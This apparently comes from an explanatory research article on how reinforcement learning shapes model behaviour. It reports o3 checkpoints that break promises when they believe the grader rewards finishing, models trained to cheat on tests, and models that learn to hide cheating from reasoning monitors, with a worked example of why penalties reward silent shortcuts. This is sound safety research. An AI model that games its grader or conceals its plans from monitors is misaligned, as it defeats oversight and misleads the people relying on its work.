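The models were checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

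| Checkpoint | Promises broken, grader believed to reward finishing | Promises broken, grader believed to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's written reasoning often made the choice explicit. In both conditions, the early checkpoint broke far fewer promises than it had before reading the documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents drew attention to honesty in general. This makes the difference between the two conditions more informative than either rate alone.

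Preferences with no moral content, such as whether to use double quotation marks in code, showed a similar trend. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training, so the models had not simply become more responsive to documents of any kind.

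Training a model directly to cheat had an even larger effect. Beliefs about the grader shifted the behaviour of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by 33 percentage points on average. After researchers trained the model to cheat on tests, the average shift was 86 points. Højmark and colleagues also cite work in which training on open cheating made models misbehave in unrelated situations, much as training on insecure code did. Telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable partly prevents this misbehaviour. That fits the persona explanation, since breaking a rule with permission doesn't imply a bad character.

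The experiment shows that beliefs about the grader can change what these checkpoints do, but it can't distinguish between all the motivations in the earlier table. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks reward for its own sake or to protect some other goal, so a schemer could produce the same results as a fitness-seeker. They also treat reward-seeking as specific to a kind of situation. For example, a model might think about graders when writing code but not in ordinary conversation.

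The o3 results come from a single run, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat them on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning, or too narrow a kind, for reward-seeking to spread. Testing this would require varying the amount and variety of reinforcement learning. Until then, the safest conclusion is that reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking but doesn't always do so.

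### Penalising what a model writes

Developers can monitor a model's written reasoning and penalise any plan to cheat. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) found that such a penalty could lead a model to cheat without writing down the plan.

The growth law makes this unsurprising. Suppose an honest solution earns an average reward of 0.6 and a shortcut earns 1, with a penalty of 1 if a monitor detects it. If the monitor catches 80% of the shortcuts that the model discusses and 10% of those it doesn't, the average rewards are:

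| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, discussed openly | 0.2 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.9 |

The penalty makes open shortcuts rarer, as intended, but silent ones still earn more reward than honest work, so they will become more common. In this example, the penalty would favour honest work only if the monitor also caught more than 40% of the silent shortcuts.

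In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Cloud (2026) found the same problem in models with between 135 million and 8 billion weights. When the monitor made systematic errors, penalties led the models to cheat in ways it didn't detect. Discarding the flagged answers didn't prevent cheating either. Cloud instead kept the monitor out of the reward, let flagged answers change only a separate set of added weights, and deleted those weights after training. This greatly reduced or stopped the cheating, and the models kept their improvement on the intended task.

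The method also connects genetic and mechanistic explanation. The training recipe assigns a behaviour to known weights, so interpretability researchers don't have to search the finished network for the parts responsible, as they normally would. They can test whether the assignment worked by deleting those weights.

### Forecasts and explanations after the fact

These results differ in how much anyone had predicted before seeing them.

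| Result | Predicted beforehand | Found or explained afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decodes likely sentences better | The direction, from the objective | The size of the gap |
| Insecure code makes GPT-4o broadly misaligned | Nothing, and experts were surprised | The role of personas and inductive bias |
| o3 increasingly follows its grader | That reinforcement learning might have this effect | The size of the effect, and its absence in Olmo 3 |
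| Hints influence a small Qwen model | The trait's link to reward, in general terms | The Price estimates, which used the updated model |

The successful forecasts mostly predict the direction of a change, in cases where the incentive is easy to identify. The Price estimates are numerical, but researchers calculated them from the results of each update. In emergent misalignment, the incentive was easy to identify but applied only to code, so it gave no reason to expect a change elsewhere.

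*Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a contest in autumn 2026 that tested forecasts of this harder kind. A research group fine-tuned models to have more or less of each of 24 behavioural tendencies and measured how this changed all 24. Before the group published its data, outsiders could submit either a table of predictions or a written theory, which a language model converted into predictions. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes. Measurement noise would have limited a perfect forecaster to about 0.85, and one with no information would have scored close to zero.

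The best outside entry, called Quine, scored 0.36 if the organisers ignored the cells it had left blank and 0.28 if they counted those cells as predictions of no change. With blanks counted as no change, scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.30, so all 16 entries did better than chance. The highest score went to a theory based on human psychology. The differences among the leaders were within the margin of error, so the contest can't establish which theory is best, but an analogy with people did as well as anything else. A possible reason, according to the persona explanation, is that models learn from human writing which traits tend to go together.
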